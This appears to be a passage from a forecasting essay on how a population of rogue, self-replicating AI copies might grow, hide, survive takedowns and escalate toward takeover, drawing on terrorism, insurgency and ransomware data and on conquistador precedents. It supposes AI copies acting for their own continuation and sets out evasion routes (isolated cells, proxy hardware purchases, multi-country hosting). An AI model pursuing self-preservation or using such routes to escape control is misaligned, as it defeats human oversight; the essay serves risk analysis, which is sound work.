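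Clauset and Gleditsch attribute the acceleration to growth. They argue that a cell takes about as long to plan an attack whatever the size of its organisation, but a large organisation has many cells working at once. Each attack brings publicity and recruits, the recruits form new cells, and attacks become more frequent. They simulated 10,000 organisations that worked this way and found the same inverse relation between experience and waiting time. The simulation leaves out the government's response.

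They also had rough estimates of peak size for some of the groups. Among the 80 that had carried out at least two deadly attacks between 1998 and 2005, larger groups killed more people because they attacked more often, not because their attacks were deadlier. Across the full set of organisations, the first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks killed 5.1.

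If this explanation is right, a rogue AI population could skip the slow work of building an organisation. Suppose a cell of ten people can attack every 120 days. An organisation of 1,000 people has 100 such cells and can attack about every 29 hours, but people usually take years to build one that large. Groups that reached a twelfth attack did so a median of 4.4 years after their first. An AI population with enough hardware could have 1,000 copies running before its first attack, so a government would lose the years of warning it gets while a human group grows.

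Clauset and Gleditsch thought that terrorism couldn't be mass-produced because people have to plan each attack around its target. They expected this to apply even to cyberterrorism, "without advances in general artificial intelligence". Such advances look much less remote now than when they wrote that. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within days of starting a new message board.

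The other half of the feedback loop, in which attacks help a group grow, applies less easily to rogue AIs. A human group can gain members from the publicity after a bombing, but publicity brings a rogue AI population no new copies and prompts companies to look for the existing ones. An attack helps the population grow only if it brings in money or hardware, as ransomware and hijacking computers do. A population trying to grow would therefore have good reason to avoid the spectacular attacks that human groups use to gain publicity.

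More frequent attacks also raise the chance of a very bad one, even if the average attack gets no worse. If one attack in a thousand is catastrophic, a group that attacks three times a year has about a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe that year, and a group that attacks 300 times has about a 26% chance. This assumes that the attacks are independent, but copies of the same model may well keep trying the same trick against targets that have already fixed the flaw.

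### Do 10,000 copies belong with groups of 10,000 members?

In Jones and Libicki's data, terrorist groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Whether this helps forecast rogue AI depends on why the large groups won.

Larger groups may have succeeded more often because of their size itself. A large group can attack more often, work on several plans at once and keep going after losses that would end a small one. On this view, success depends on labour, and 10,000 copies supply at least as much labour as 10,000 people. They might supply more, since a copy can work 168 hours a week and people with ordinary jobs often work about 40. A rogue AI population with 10,000 capable copies would then belong in the most successful class, and could reach that size in months.

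Alternatively, the large groups may have won because of the things that made them large. For a group to have 10,000 members, each of them has to decide that joining is worth the risk, or live where the group can force them to join. Other people have to feed and hide them. Such a group usually controls some territory, where many residents may accept it as a legitimate authority. These advantages would help it win even with half as many fighters. If a rogue AI population has 10,000 copies, we can infer only that it has found enough hardware to run them.

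We could separate these explanations by studying groups whose size changed for reasons unrelated to their popularity. Some groups have abducted many of their fighters, and others have hired them with a foreign government's money. If those groups won as often as equally large groups of volunteers, size itself would seem to matter. If they did no better than small groups, size would look more like a symptom of popularity. The Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda abducted many thousands of children and survived for decades without coming close to taking power, which fits the second explanation, but it is only one group.

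Knowing how large each group was in its second year would also help, because researchers could then check whether early size predicts later victory among groups with similar support and territory. Jones and Libicki's figures can't be used for this because they record only each group's peak size.

Experimenters could vary the number of AI copies directly, giving 10, 100 and 1,000 copies the same task and starting money in a sealed network with a team of defenders. They could then measure how long each population lasted and how much damage it did. If 1,000 copies did no better than 100, there would be no reason to treat 10,000 as an army. The experiment would show how much extra copies help a rogue AI population, but not what 10,000 copies would achieve against a real government.

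Larger size probably causes a group to attack more often, since the explanation is simple and the data on waiting times fit it. We have much less reason to think that size alone causes victory. Winning usually requires a government to give something up, and Clauset and Gleditsch didn't study whether attacks made governments do that.

### When a rate carries over

Statisticians call a finding transportable when there is good reason to apply it to a population other than the one it came from. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives conditions under which experimental results from one population can be used to estimate a causal effect in another. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers usually list what could go wrong with such a transfer and seldom state the assumptions that would justify it.

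In their main example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know how well it would work in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the answer for New York is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

Here do(x) means that the experimenter assigns treatment x, y is the outcome and z is a person's age. The asterisk marks quantities for New York. The formula multiplies the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the products. Suppose the treatment cures 30% of young people and 10% of old people. If 80% of people in Los Angeles are young, it cures 26% of them overall. If half the people in New York are young, it will cure 20% there.

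The calculation can go wrong if z is only a proxy for the variable that changes the treatment's effect. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with skill in a language, which tends to go with age but doesn't change how well the treatment works. Suppose the two cities have the same mix of ages, but New Yorkers learn the language earlier. Then the treatment works equally well in both cities even though skill levels differ. Adjusting for skill would introduce an error, because a New Yorker with a given level of skill is likely to be younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same skill. Researchers can't detect this problem from the data on skill alone, so they need to know how people in each city acquired the skill.

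Group size may be a stand-in of the same kind. Suppose that popular support is what wins, and size merely goes with it. Then the chance that a rogue AI population of a given size wins is

P\*(win | size) = Σ P(win | support) P\*(support | size),

where the asterisk now marks rogue AI populations and the sum is over levels of support. To see how much this matters, imagine that armed groups with mass support win 30% of the time and those without it win 2%, whatever their size. If 85% of groups with more than 10,000 members have mass support, those groups will win about 26% of the time, which is close to what Jones and Libicki found. If no rogue AI population has mass support, one with 10,000 copies will win 2% of the time. A forecaster who matched it to human groups by size would overestimate its chances by a factor of 13.

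The percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Estimating the 2% requires data on human groups that were large and unpopular. Jones and Libicki's data contain only 30 groups with more than 10,000 members, so if 15% of them lacked mass support, the estimate would rest on four or five groups. Somebody would also have to measure each group's support without looking at whether it won.

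Even perfect data on support would leave other differences between AIs and human fighters unadjusted. Copies can share everything they learn, they don't get tired, and one flaw may disable them all at once. No armed group has had members like that, so there is no human subgroup whose results a forecaster could reweight. Pearl and Bareinboim's method also starts from experiments, and nobody assigns members to insurgencies at random. It gives no reason to transfer any result between two populations that might differ in every mechanism that affects the outcome.

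Forecasters shouldn't apply the success rate of large armed groups to large rogue AI populations. The rate for all new groups is a better starting point, because using it doesn't require assuming that copies have whatever made the large groups popular. Forecasters who use it still have to assume that the advantages and disadvantages of being software, overall, leave a new population about as likely to escalate as a new armed group.

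### Does more labour make a population easier to find?

If labour is the main advantage of a rogue AI population, it matters whether the population can use it without being caught. People who worry about autonomous replication tend to think it can. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) called the threat under-discussed, warned that the world was approaching a point of no return, and proposed a nonproliferation treaty. Sceptics answer that labour is also a liability, because more copies leave more traces and the payments for their hardware are fairly easy to police.

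The sceptics think that δ in the growth equation rises with n, so that a larger population loses a larger share of its copies each month. If that share rises steeply enough, every population eventually stops growing, even with hardware to spare. In the cartel model, police make the same number of arrests however many members there are, so the share lost falls as the cartel grows. If the same holds for AI populations, one that gets past the dangerous early period becomes safer as it grows.

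If finding one cell does not change investigators' chance of finding another, a larger population is much easier to detect but no easier to eliminate. Suppose that investigators have a 1% chance of finding any given cell in a month. With 10 cells, they have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. With 500 cells, they are almost certain to find at least one, but they will find only about five, which is 1% of the population.

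The sceptics' claim is right if one discovery leads to others. If all 500 cells paid from the same account, finding one could expose the rest, and a larger population would be more likely to lose everything in a given month. One reply to the sceptics is that a careful population would use some of its labour to keep its cells separate. Another is that hardware is harder to control than they suppose, since the copies could pay people to buy processors in shops or to set up fake start-ups that rent them. Strict rules in some countries would also give other countries a reason to be lax.

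Those who expect rogue copies to survive don't generally expect them to get a large share of the world's processors, and sceptics can concede that a few copies might survive somewhere. The two sides disagree most about what would happen if a government tried to slow AI development. One side argues that countries able to agree on a slowdown could also agree to cut off rogue copies. The other replies that cutting off the copies would be harder, because they are hidden and don't have known addresses and employees as companies do. If the copies weren't cut off, they might catch up with developers who had stopped.

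Developers and governments will also have AI labour, probably far more than a rogue AI population will. Whether that is enough depends partly on how they are willing to use it. For example, the surest way to keep a rogue AI population off badly defended computers might be to break into those computers first, which would usually be illegal.

Cells that share no accounts, tools or messages can't divide up a large task or pass on what they learn, a disadvantage that is easy to overlook when comparing them with insurgencies. Under the rule given earlier, they count as separate groups. A population of 10,000 copies in 500 isolated cells would have the labour of 500 groups of 20, so forecasters shouldn't assume it has both the secrecy of small groups and the strength of a large one.

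A large model also limits how small a cell can be, because each cell has to hold a complete set of weights. Five terabytes of weights would fill the memory of about 64 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At a dollar an hour per processor, renting them would cost roughly $47,000 a month. Those processors could run many copies at once, which would lower the cost per copy. But a hundred isolated cells would need 6,400 processors and about $4.7 million a month, and investigators could look for the payments. A smaller model would cost less to hide, but it would also be less capable of anything that a government would need to worry about.

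## Adjusting for digital territory and for the ways groups end

Many of the armed groups that fought civil wars controlled land, but a rogue AI population would control none. How much that matters depends on what the land did for those groups. It gave fighters a safe place to rest, train and store weapons. It let the groups raise money by taxing farms, mines and roads. It also supplied recruits, who lived nearby and often found it hard to refuse.

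Holding land also makes rebels vulnerable. An army that knows which valley they hold knows where to attack, and if they abandon the valley they lose the income from it. Residents may also inform on them. In Uganda, new rebel groups depended on their neighbours keeping quiet.

Of the advantages territory gives armed groups, refuge has the closest digital counterpart. In 2014, Gaibulloev and Sandler published a second study of their 586 terrorist groups, on how the groups ended. Groups in mountainous or tropical countries were less likely to be defeated by police or soldiers, presumably because they had more places to hide. Groups with bases in more than one country were also less likely to be defeated by force, because the host governments have to act together and rarely do. Only 27% of the groups had bases in more than one country, whereas AI copies could rent processors in a dozen countries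 without physically crossing a border.

This refuge is less secure than a jungle, though, because every server is in a country that some state governs, usually in a building that a company owns. Unlike rebels, who can shoot at approaching soldiers, a copy can't stop a hosting company from switching off its machine, so it can only try to be running somewhere else as well.

Rogue AI copies have almost no counterpart to taxation. They can earn, steal or extort money, but they need a customer or a victim each time, while an armed group that holds a road can charge everyone who uses it. Copies don't need recruits. Their nearest equivalent to conscription would be hijacking computers.

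The disadvantages of holding land mostly shrink too. Seizing a server removes only the copies on it if other copies of the weights exist elsewhere. The people who might report the AIs are now hosting companies, internet providers and the owners of hijacked devices. They have no family ties to the AIs and don't fear violent reprisals from them, so they have less reason to keep quiet than Ugandan villagers did. But they also see much less. The owner of an infected TV box may notice only that it has become slow.

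On balance, the lack of land should make a rogue AI population harder to wipe out but less able to threaten a state. An army could not besiege it, but it would have no steady revenue, no residents to govern and no territory to bargain with.

### Ransomware crews

Ransomware crews are the human groups that come closest to living this way. They extort money by locking or stealing data, and they hold no land. Many have a core group that writes the software and runs a leak site, where it names victims and publishes the data of those who refuse to pay. Freelancers called affiliates carry out the break-ins. They usually keep 70% to 80% of the ransom, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026).

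Researchers mostly count crews by their leak sites, so they are really counting brands. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found 117 brands that claimed at least one victim between July and September 2026, up from 91 in the previous quarter. Black Kite's *Threat Actors Surge* (2026) counts every brand that has announced a victim in the past 12 months, which gives a higher figure. That count rose from 61 in 2023 to 146 in June 2026. Both counts rely on the criminals' own claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) cites one count in which crews claimed 2,627 attacks in the third quarter of 2026, and victims had confirmed only 247 of them.

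Check Point's figures also imply a rate of turnover among brands. Of the 117 brands active in the third quarter, 51 had not posted a victim in the second, so 66 of the second quarter's 91 brands carried on and 25, or 27%, fell silent. At that rate, only 28% would still be posting after a year. But some silent brands resume posting. Nine of the 51 had returned after a break, and the other 42 were new.

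Black Kite puts the median lifespan of brands first seen between April and September 2025 at 4.9 months, compared with 12.8 months for those first seen a year earlier. If the risk of ending were constant, 82% of the newer brands and 48% of the older ones would end within a year. The higher cluster of first-year failure rates for terrorist groups, 59% to 74%, falls between those two percentages.

The drop from 12.8 to 4.9 months may be partly an artefact of a short observation window. Black Kite says that it observed both sets of brands for equally long, but the newer ones appeared only nine to fifteen months before its counts end in June 2026, which makes a median of 12.8 months hard to reach.

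A brand can also end while the people behind it carry on. If one crew uses four names for nine months each, a list of brands will show four groups that failed in their first year.

*Showing the Receipts* (2024) traced ransom payments to look for links between differently named groups, and found that most ransomware families, the different strains of the software, overlapped heavily with one another. An overlap may mean that one crew changed its name, or that two crews shared affiliates or a money launderer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026) reports that NCC Group, a security company, describes the brands that appeared in 2026 as newly observed brands rather than new threat actors, because experienced criminals may be running them.

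A rogue AI population wouldn't need a brand, so investigators would have to work out which copies belonged together from their weights, accounts and tools. Copies that moved to new hosts and changed their weights through further training could look like a new population, while two unrelated populations that ran the same open-weight model might look like one. A population with no running copies could also return with most of its skills if its weights survived on a disk and someone started them again.

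### What takedowns achieve

In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues studied 134 crews that listed 12,250 victims between February 2020 and March 2024. They also collected 29 interventions against crews, including arrests, sanctions and seizures of the servers that hosted leak sites. Of the 17 crews that had an active leak site when the authorities intervened, eight carried on, seven stopped and two came back under another name. Those that carried on typically listed fewer victims than before.

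Crews stopped most often after the authorities seized a leak-site server, although nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts interviewed thought such seizures were only symbolic.

Seven out of 17 is 41%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 64%. We also don't know how many of the seven stopped because of the intervention. Meurs and colleagues cite an average lifespan for ransomware strains of 70 days in 2022, down from 265 in 2020, so some of these crews might have stopped soon anyway. But the authorities tended to target crews with many victims and long-running sites, which were probably more durable than average. A crew that rebranded well enough to fool the researchers would also count as having stopped.

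Whether a takedown seems to have worked can depend on when it is judged. An international operation disrupted LockBit, then one of the biggest ransomware crews, in 2024. The operation looked like a failure by the first quarter of 2026, when LockBit was back in fourth place with 163 victims, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026). LockBit then listed fewer victims each quarter and had dropped out of the top ten by the third quarter. Help Net Security reports that its former affiliates may have found new partners and declined to return.

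When a crew disappears, its affiliates often go elsewhere. RansomHub, then the leading crew, stopped abruptly in April 2025 for unclear reasons. Its affiliates had been listing about 75 victims a month. The next quarter, a rival called Qilin went from 35 victims a month to almost 70, and Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* (2025) concludes that many of RansomHub's affiliates had apparently moved there. Black Kite thinks the data can't support a direct link. Even if the newcomers accounted for all of Qilin's growth, that growth would equal less than half of RansomHub's former output.

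Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, separate a takedown's effect on one crew from its effect on the whole ransomware trade. The trade has kept growing, with claimed victims rising from about 5,400 in 2023 to more than 8,000 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Takedowns and arrests didn't slow down ransomware in 2025*. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* explains that police mainly target core groups and their servers, which leaves affiliates free to join another crew or start one.

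But nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the takedowns. Paul Foster of Britain's National Crime Agency told Computer Weekly that attacks had been accelerating before the LockBit operation and then levelled off, though he expected them to rise again unless the operations continued. Crews also find it harder to get paid. Help Net Security cites an estimate that 28% of victims paid in 2025, the lowest share on record.

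Websites that sell attacks that knock other sites offline are even harder to shut down for good. The authorities seized two batches of them, in December 2022 and May 2023. Some operators gave up, but *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) found that many sites returned quickly, a few within hours. Operators also extended their customers' subscriptions to make up for the downtime.

### What crews need that copies might not

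Crews recover because skilled people remain free, but those people are also their main weakness. In 2026, Spanish and German police working with Europol dismantled the KillSec crew and arrested three people, including a suspected operator who was 16. Police can offer people they arrest a lighter sentence in return for names. They couldn't arrest a copy of an AI, but they could arrest anyone helping it.

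Many crews also rely on a state to leave them alone. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) describes Russia as a conditional haven. Russian authorities have raided services that move criminals' money, such as Cryptex, but have largely spared senior members of Conti and Trickbot, two linked groups with apparent contacts in Russian intelligence. Western police operations have damaged trust among criminals, and affiliates now complain about scams and impostors.

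A rogue AI population might need less of this support. Copies don't have to live in a country that refuses to extradite them. They could pay some hosting companies directly in cryptocurrency, which would reduce their need for money launderers. Copies with the same weights might also trust each other more easily than thieves do, although an investigator who captured one could study it and learn to impersonate the rest. But they would still need hosts, and a state that found them useful could protect them just by leaving certain data centres alone.

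The short lifespans of ransomware brands are therefore a poor guide to how long a rogue AI population would last. The affiliates who outlive a brand are probably a better comparison, because copying would keep a population supplied with experienced workers.

Crews have also occasionally threatened a state, by the thirty-day test proposed earlier. In 2022, Conti's attack on Costa Rica kept the finance ministry's online tax and customs systems down for more than a month, and the president declared a national emergency. It is unclear how many other crews have done something similar. The rate would be 0.7% if one of the 134 crews in Meurs and colleagues' data had passed the test, and 2.2% if three had. This range is not far from the estimated 2% to 3% of new armed groups that reach 1,000 battle deaths in a year.

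### Competing risks

A takedown is only one way for a group to end. Statisticians use the term competing risks for several possible endings, of which the first to happen prevents the others. If the police break up a group in its third year, nobody finds out whether it would have signed a peace agreement in its fifth. Let Tⱼ be the time at which a group would reach ending j if nothing else ended it first. The records contain only

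T = min(T₁, T₂, …, T_J)

and the ending that happened at that time.

Gaibulloev and Sandler's 2014 study took this approach. By 2007, 36% of their 586 groups were still active. Police or soldiers had defeated 19%, another 22% had splintered, and 23% had joined politics or won. The study merged politics with victory, partly because it saw both as ways of joining the established political order, and only 25 groups had won. For each year of a group's life, the model estimates the probability of each ending:

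Pr(ending j) = exp(zⱼ) / (1 + exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

The score zⱼ depends on the group's age and characteristics. Each ending has its own set of weights because something that protects a group from the police may do nothing to keep it from splitting up. The 1 in the denominator represents staying active.

Larger groups were much less likely to be defeated. For an otherwise average group, the modeled yearly chance of defeat is about 3% with ten members, 1% with 100 and 0.2% with 10,000. Going from ten members to 100 reduces the chance of ending through politics or victory by only about 29%. Having several bases lowered the risks of defeat and splintering but had no clear effect on the chance of ending through politics or victory. Religious groups were less likely than others to end in those ways, and so were groups that wanted territory, revolution or a new regime.

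The effect of having several bases seems the most likely to carry over to AI, because it comes from governments failing to cooperate and doesn't depend on who the members are. The effect of size is less reliable, since the study again used each group's peak size. The model also can't show which groups win, because it merges victory with politics.

### Which endings apply to copies

Jones and Libicki kept the endings separate, so their categories are easier to consider one by one. Policing, which ended 107 of their groups, would still apply to rogue AIs but would work differently. Deleting one copy would usually hurt a group less than arresting a leader who is hard to replace. But a captured copy could be a better source than any informant. Investigators could run it thousands of times on a sealed network, see where it tries to hide, and search the same kinds of places for other copies. Policing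 might therefore fail against scattered copies for a long time and then suddenly succeed against most of them.

Military force ended only 20 groups, and it would matter even less against a rogue AI population. The obvious targets are data centres, which mostly belong to third parties and serve other customers. A military cyber unit could hunt for copies, but its work would look much like policing. Force would matter more if a hostile state were sheltering the population.

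Rogue AI populations are less prone to splintering than human groups, which often split over money or leadership. The founder of The Gentlemen, one of the two largest ransomware crews of 2026, apparently left Qilin after a dispute over an unpaid cut, then lured former colleagues away by offering them 90% of each ransom. Copies with the same weights have fewer reasons to split, though different owners or further training could divide them. Even if a rogue population did split, the threat would remain, because there would then be two populations.

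Victory, which ended 27 groups, is hard to apply to AI populations. A population that wants money or processors never reaches a point where it has won and can stop. Only one with a limited aim, such as getting a particular law repealed, could win and disband.

The largest category is politics, with 114 groups, and people disagree about whether it has a counterpart for rogue AIs. Sceptics can point out that a government would have nobody to sign an agreement with. Copies in separate cells can't make promises for each other, no court would enforce a contract with them, and nobody could confirm that the last hidden copy had stopped. Rebels often have supporters whom a government wants to win over, which gives it a reason to make concessions, but copies might have no supporters. An amnesty could also reward whoever released them.

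However, a settlement might cost less than years of takedowns. Copies whose main goal was to keep running might accept a place on a supervised server or a promise to store their weights. If one copy accepted an offer, others with the same weights probably would too. Many of the 114 groups gave up violence without signing an agreement, and copies could similarly switch to lawful work if somebody allowed it. Ransomware victims already negotiate with crews, and Russia's tolerance of useful criminals is a settlement of a sort, although the crime continues.

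The chance of a settlement with a rogue AI population depends heavily on whether the copies would keep a promise and whether a government could check that they had. Nobody knows either yet. Settlement is probably less likely than with an armed group, but there is no good reason to set its probability at zero.

A population of copies could also end in ways that have no separate category in Jones and Libicki's data. It could run out of money or hardware, or it could become obsolete. A model that earned enough to keep itself running one year might be too weak to compete with newer models two years later, and it could not easily train a replacement.

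### What happens if settlement is impossible

If a forecaster decides that no rogue AI population will ever settle, the obvious adjustment is to remove the 114 groups that turned to politics from the 268 whose members gave up terrorism. The 27 victories then make up 18% of the remaining 154 groups, up from 10% of the original 268, so victory looks almost twice as likely.

This adjustment is wrong because it deletes groups that would still have existed. A group that can't settle may keep fighting, and then the police may break it up, the army may defeat it or it may win. The victory rate could have been anywhere from 10%, if none of the 114 had won, to 53% (141 of 268), if all of them had. A rate of 18% would require about 20 of the 114 to have won, the same proportion as among the groups that didn't settle.

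Even if that proportion is right, the extra victories take time. For example, suppose that groups end at yearly rates of 4.3% through politics, 4.7% through police or military force and 1% through victory. These rates match the recorded shares and leave out splintering. If the risks are independent, the chance that a group has won by year t is

(v/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)),

where v is the yearly rate of victory and λ is the total rate of ending.

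| | Won within five years | Still active after five years | Won eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement possible | 3.9% | 61% | 10% |
| Settlement impossible | 4.4% | 75% | 18% |

Removing settlement as a possible ending raises the chance of victory over five years by only half a percentage point. Its main effect is to leave more groups still active when the five years end.

The risks probably aren't independent, either. Governments may settle with groups because those groups are strong, as El Salvador's government did with the FMLN. In Gaibulloev and Sandler's data, the groups that ended through politics or victory were the largest on average. Without a settlement, such groups might have won more often than the rest. Other groups settled because they had little desire to fight, and they would hardly ever have won. We can't tell from the records which effect is larger, because they show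 only the first ending for each group.

Removing one risk can also change the others. A government that has nobody to negotiate with may put more effort into policing, and rebels with no hope of an amnesty may fight harder.

A rogue AI forecast is mainly about escalation, but the ways groups end affect it because a group that has ended can't escalate. If groups escalated at 1% a year in the example above, removing settlement would raise the five-year chance of escalation from 3.9% to 4.4%. The effect after escalation could be larger. Politics accounted for 18 of the 42 endings among Jones and Libicki's groups in insurgencies, more than any other cause. If a rogue AI population came to threaten a state and neither side could settle, it couldn't end in the way those groups most often did.

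## How famous escalations distort the estimate

People estimating how far a small group can go tend to think of groups that went very far. At the start of 1917, the Bolsheviks had perhaps 20,000 members in an empire of more than 150 million people, and their leader, Lenin, was living in Switzerland. They took power that autumn. The Taliban began in 1994 as a band of religious students near Kandahar and captured Kabul two years later. By 2010, the group that became the Islamic State had lost most of its leaders, but in 2014 it took Mosul and declared a caliphate in Iraq and Syria. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham held little more than a corner of north-western Syria when it launched its offensive in November 2024, and Damascus fell less than two weeks later.

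A forecaster who pictures a rogue AI population as the next Bolshevik party will probably overestimate its chance of escalating. Historians study the early days of these four groups mainly because of what the groups did later. Every group on the list escalated, so the list would look the same whether one in three new groups escalates or one in a thousand.

### Selection on the outcome

Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, meaning the outcome a study is trying to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how it had distorted research on economic growth. Many scholars had studied fast-growing Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control of workers, so the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. But they couldn't tell from those five countries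 whether slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as much.

Geddes scored developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones. Differences in repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Geddes argued that the five success stories had never supported the theory. She didn't claim to have refuted it, since other differences between countries could be hiding a real effect.

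A sample can also favour one outcome by accident. When Geddes looked only at East Asia, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. But East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year and African countries by 1.0%, so choosing countries by region amounted to choosing them by growth. Forecasters make the same mistake if they choose armed groups by fame, because groups usually become famous by escalating.

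Someone looking only at the four victories might conclude that a small group facing a failing state will probably win. Russia was losing a world war in 1917, Afghanistan and Syria were in the middle of civil wars, and Iraq's army collapsed at Mosul. In her well-known account of the Russian revolution, which Geddes discusses, Theda Skocpol also gives an important role to military defeat, which split the country's elite.

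Many other groups faced the same failing states as the famous winners and lost. The Socialist Revolutionaries won more votes than the Bolsheviks in Russia's election of November 1917 but lost the struggle for power. The Taliban defeated several older Afghan factions, and Syria had dozens of rebel groups. If twenty rival groups are fighting for a capital that only one can hold, their average chance of taking it can't exceed 5%, however weak the government is.

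### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes three of the most striking cases, all about five hundred years old. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and recruited peoples who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault on the capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague, and captured the emperor at what was supposed to be a peaceful meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

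Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to argue that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. The conquistadors began with a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought among themselves. Kokotajlo thinks they had better technology, though not overwhelmingly better, and were also better at strategy and diplomacy, perhaps because they had more practice. He concludes that a small AI taking over "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people often think.

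Kokotajlo anticipated the obvious objection that he left out the expeditions that failed. He replied that three such conquerors from one small region in one period can't be a coincidence, and that dozens of lesser conquests followed. He also denied that there were many failures to count, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean to try to conquer. Kokotajlo hadn't heard of Afonso when he started writing, but he predicted from the other two cases that he would find a third, so finding Afonso was a rough test of the pattern.

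That prediction is decent evidence that Cortés and Pizarro weren't just lucky. It doesn't show how often expeditions succeeded, because Kokotajlo went looking for another success. Anyone looking for failures would have found some too. Pánfilo de Narváez, who tried to arrest Cortés in 1520 and was defeated, later led an expedition to Florida. About 300 men marched inland in 1528, and four of them eventually reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto landed in Florida with more than 600 men in 1539 and died three years later without founding a colony. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513.

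Kokotajlo could reply that Narváez and de Soto weren't attacking empires. If we count only attacks on large empires, the success rate may have been high, but there are only a few cases. The contrast also suggests that Cortés and Pizarro benefited from having an emperor to capture.

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that diseases from Europe accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then removed the restriction after reading three history books. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he likewise said that further reading had not changed his overall opinion. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without the help of a plague. But Afonso wanted only ports, so his success is weaker evidence about conquering whole societies.

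Kokotajlo's essay shows that small forces have occasionally conquered much larger societies. One real example is enough to refute the claim that something is impossible, no matter how the example was chosen. But Kokotajlo later used the cases to argue that Joe Carlsmith's estimate of a probability was too low. Carlsmith had given a 40% chance that a misaligned AI would take over the world if it had already escaped, sought power and caused at least a trillion dollars of damage. If that estimate rested on a belief that takeover requires godlike powers, the conquistadors are a good reason to raise it, but they can't show by how much, because that depends on how many similar attempts failed.

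Cortés and Pizarro are also a poor match for a newly formed group. They arrived with armed men and a claim to speak for a powerful king, which Kokotajlo concedes may have been crucial in getting them access to the emperors.

### How comparisons steer judgement

Forecasters seldom choose a comparison by going through a complete list of past cases, and an irrelevant detail can suggest one. In Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional who played in the same position.

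Gilovich also asked 42 political science students how the United States should respond to an invented international crisis. Some read a version with incidental reminders of the Second World War, and others read one with reminders of Vietnam. For example, refugees fled in boxcars in the first version and in small boats in the second. These details had no bearing on the right response, but students who read the Second World War version were more inclined to recommend intervention.

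Descriptions of rogue AI contain similar cues. The same copies on the same servers sound like insurgents when described as "cells" operating from a "safe haven", and like a botnet when described as an "infection" that "spreads".

Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, studied how people extend a comparison they have been given. Supporters of the 1991 Gulf War often likened Saddam Hussein to Hitler. In the first two days of the war, the researchers asked 122 students in Los Angeles who or what in the Second World War matched President Bush, the United States, Kuwait and so on, and told them to answer whether or not they thought the comparison was appropriate.

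Only 42 of the students gave answers complete enough for the main analysis, and 34 of those (81%) matched Bush with a leader of the same country they matched with the United States. They matched Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with itself in the 1940s, or Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain.

In a second experiment, 76 students read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but with different emphases, and then matched Bush and the United States with a leader and a country from that war. The two consistent answers were Roosevelt and the United States, or Churchill and Britain. Among students who gave one of these answers, 11 who read the history emphasising Roosevelt and American supplies chose the first pair and one chose the second. Of those who read the history emphasising Churchill and the British, two chose the first pair and 11 chose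 the second. The other two histories were written to get students to match Bush with one country's leader and the United States with the other country, but 86% of the readers who gave usable answers still kept leader and country together.

According to the earlier research that Spellman and Holyoak review, surface resemblance matters most when people are recalling a past case. Once they have one, they pay more attention to whether the roles and causes match. A poorly chosen comparison can therefore become more convincing as people fill it in, because each match makes the next seem natural. If AI copies are insurgents, servers become villages, hosting companies become neighbours who might inform on them, and a takedown becomes a raid. But a consistent set of matches doesn't show that rogue AI populations escalate as often as insurgencies, just as the students' consistent answers didn't show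 that Saddam Hussein was like Hitler.

*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) argues that American officials used analogies to work out what to do in Vietnam in 1965, as well as to justify it. The Korean War was especially influential. Officials inferred from it that American troops could save South Vietnam but that attacking the North too hard might bring in China, which helps to explain why President Johnson escalated step by step. George Ball, a senior official who opposed the war, compared it to France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but he lost the argument.

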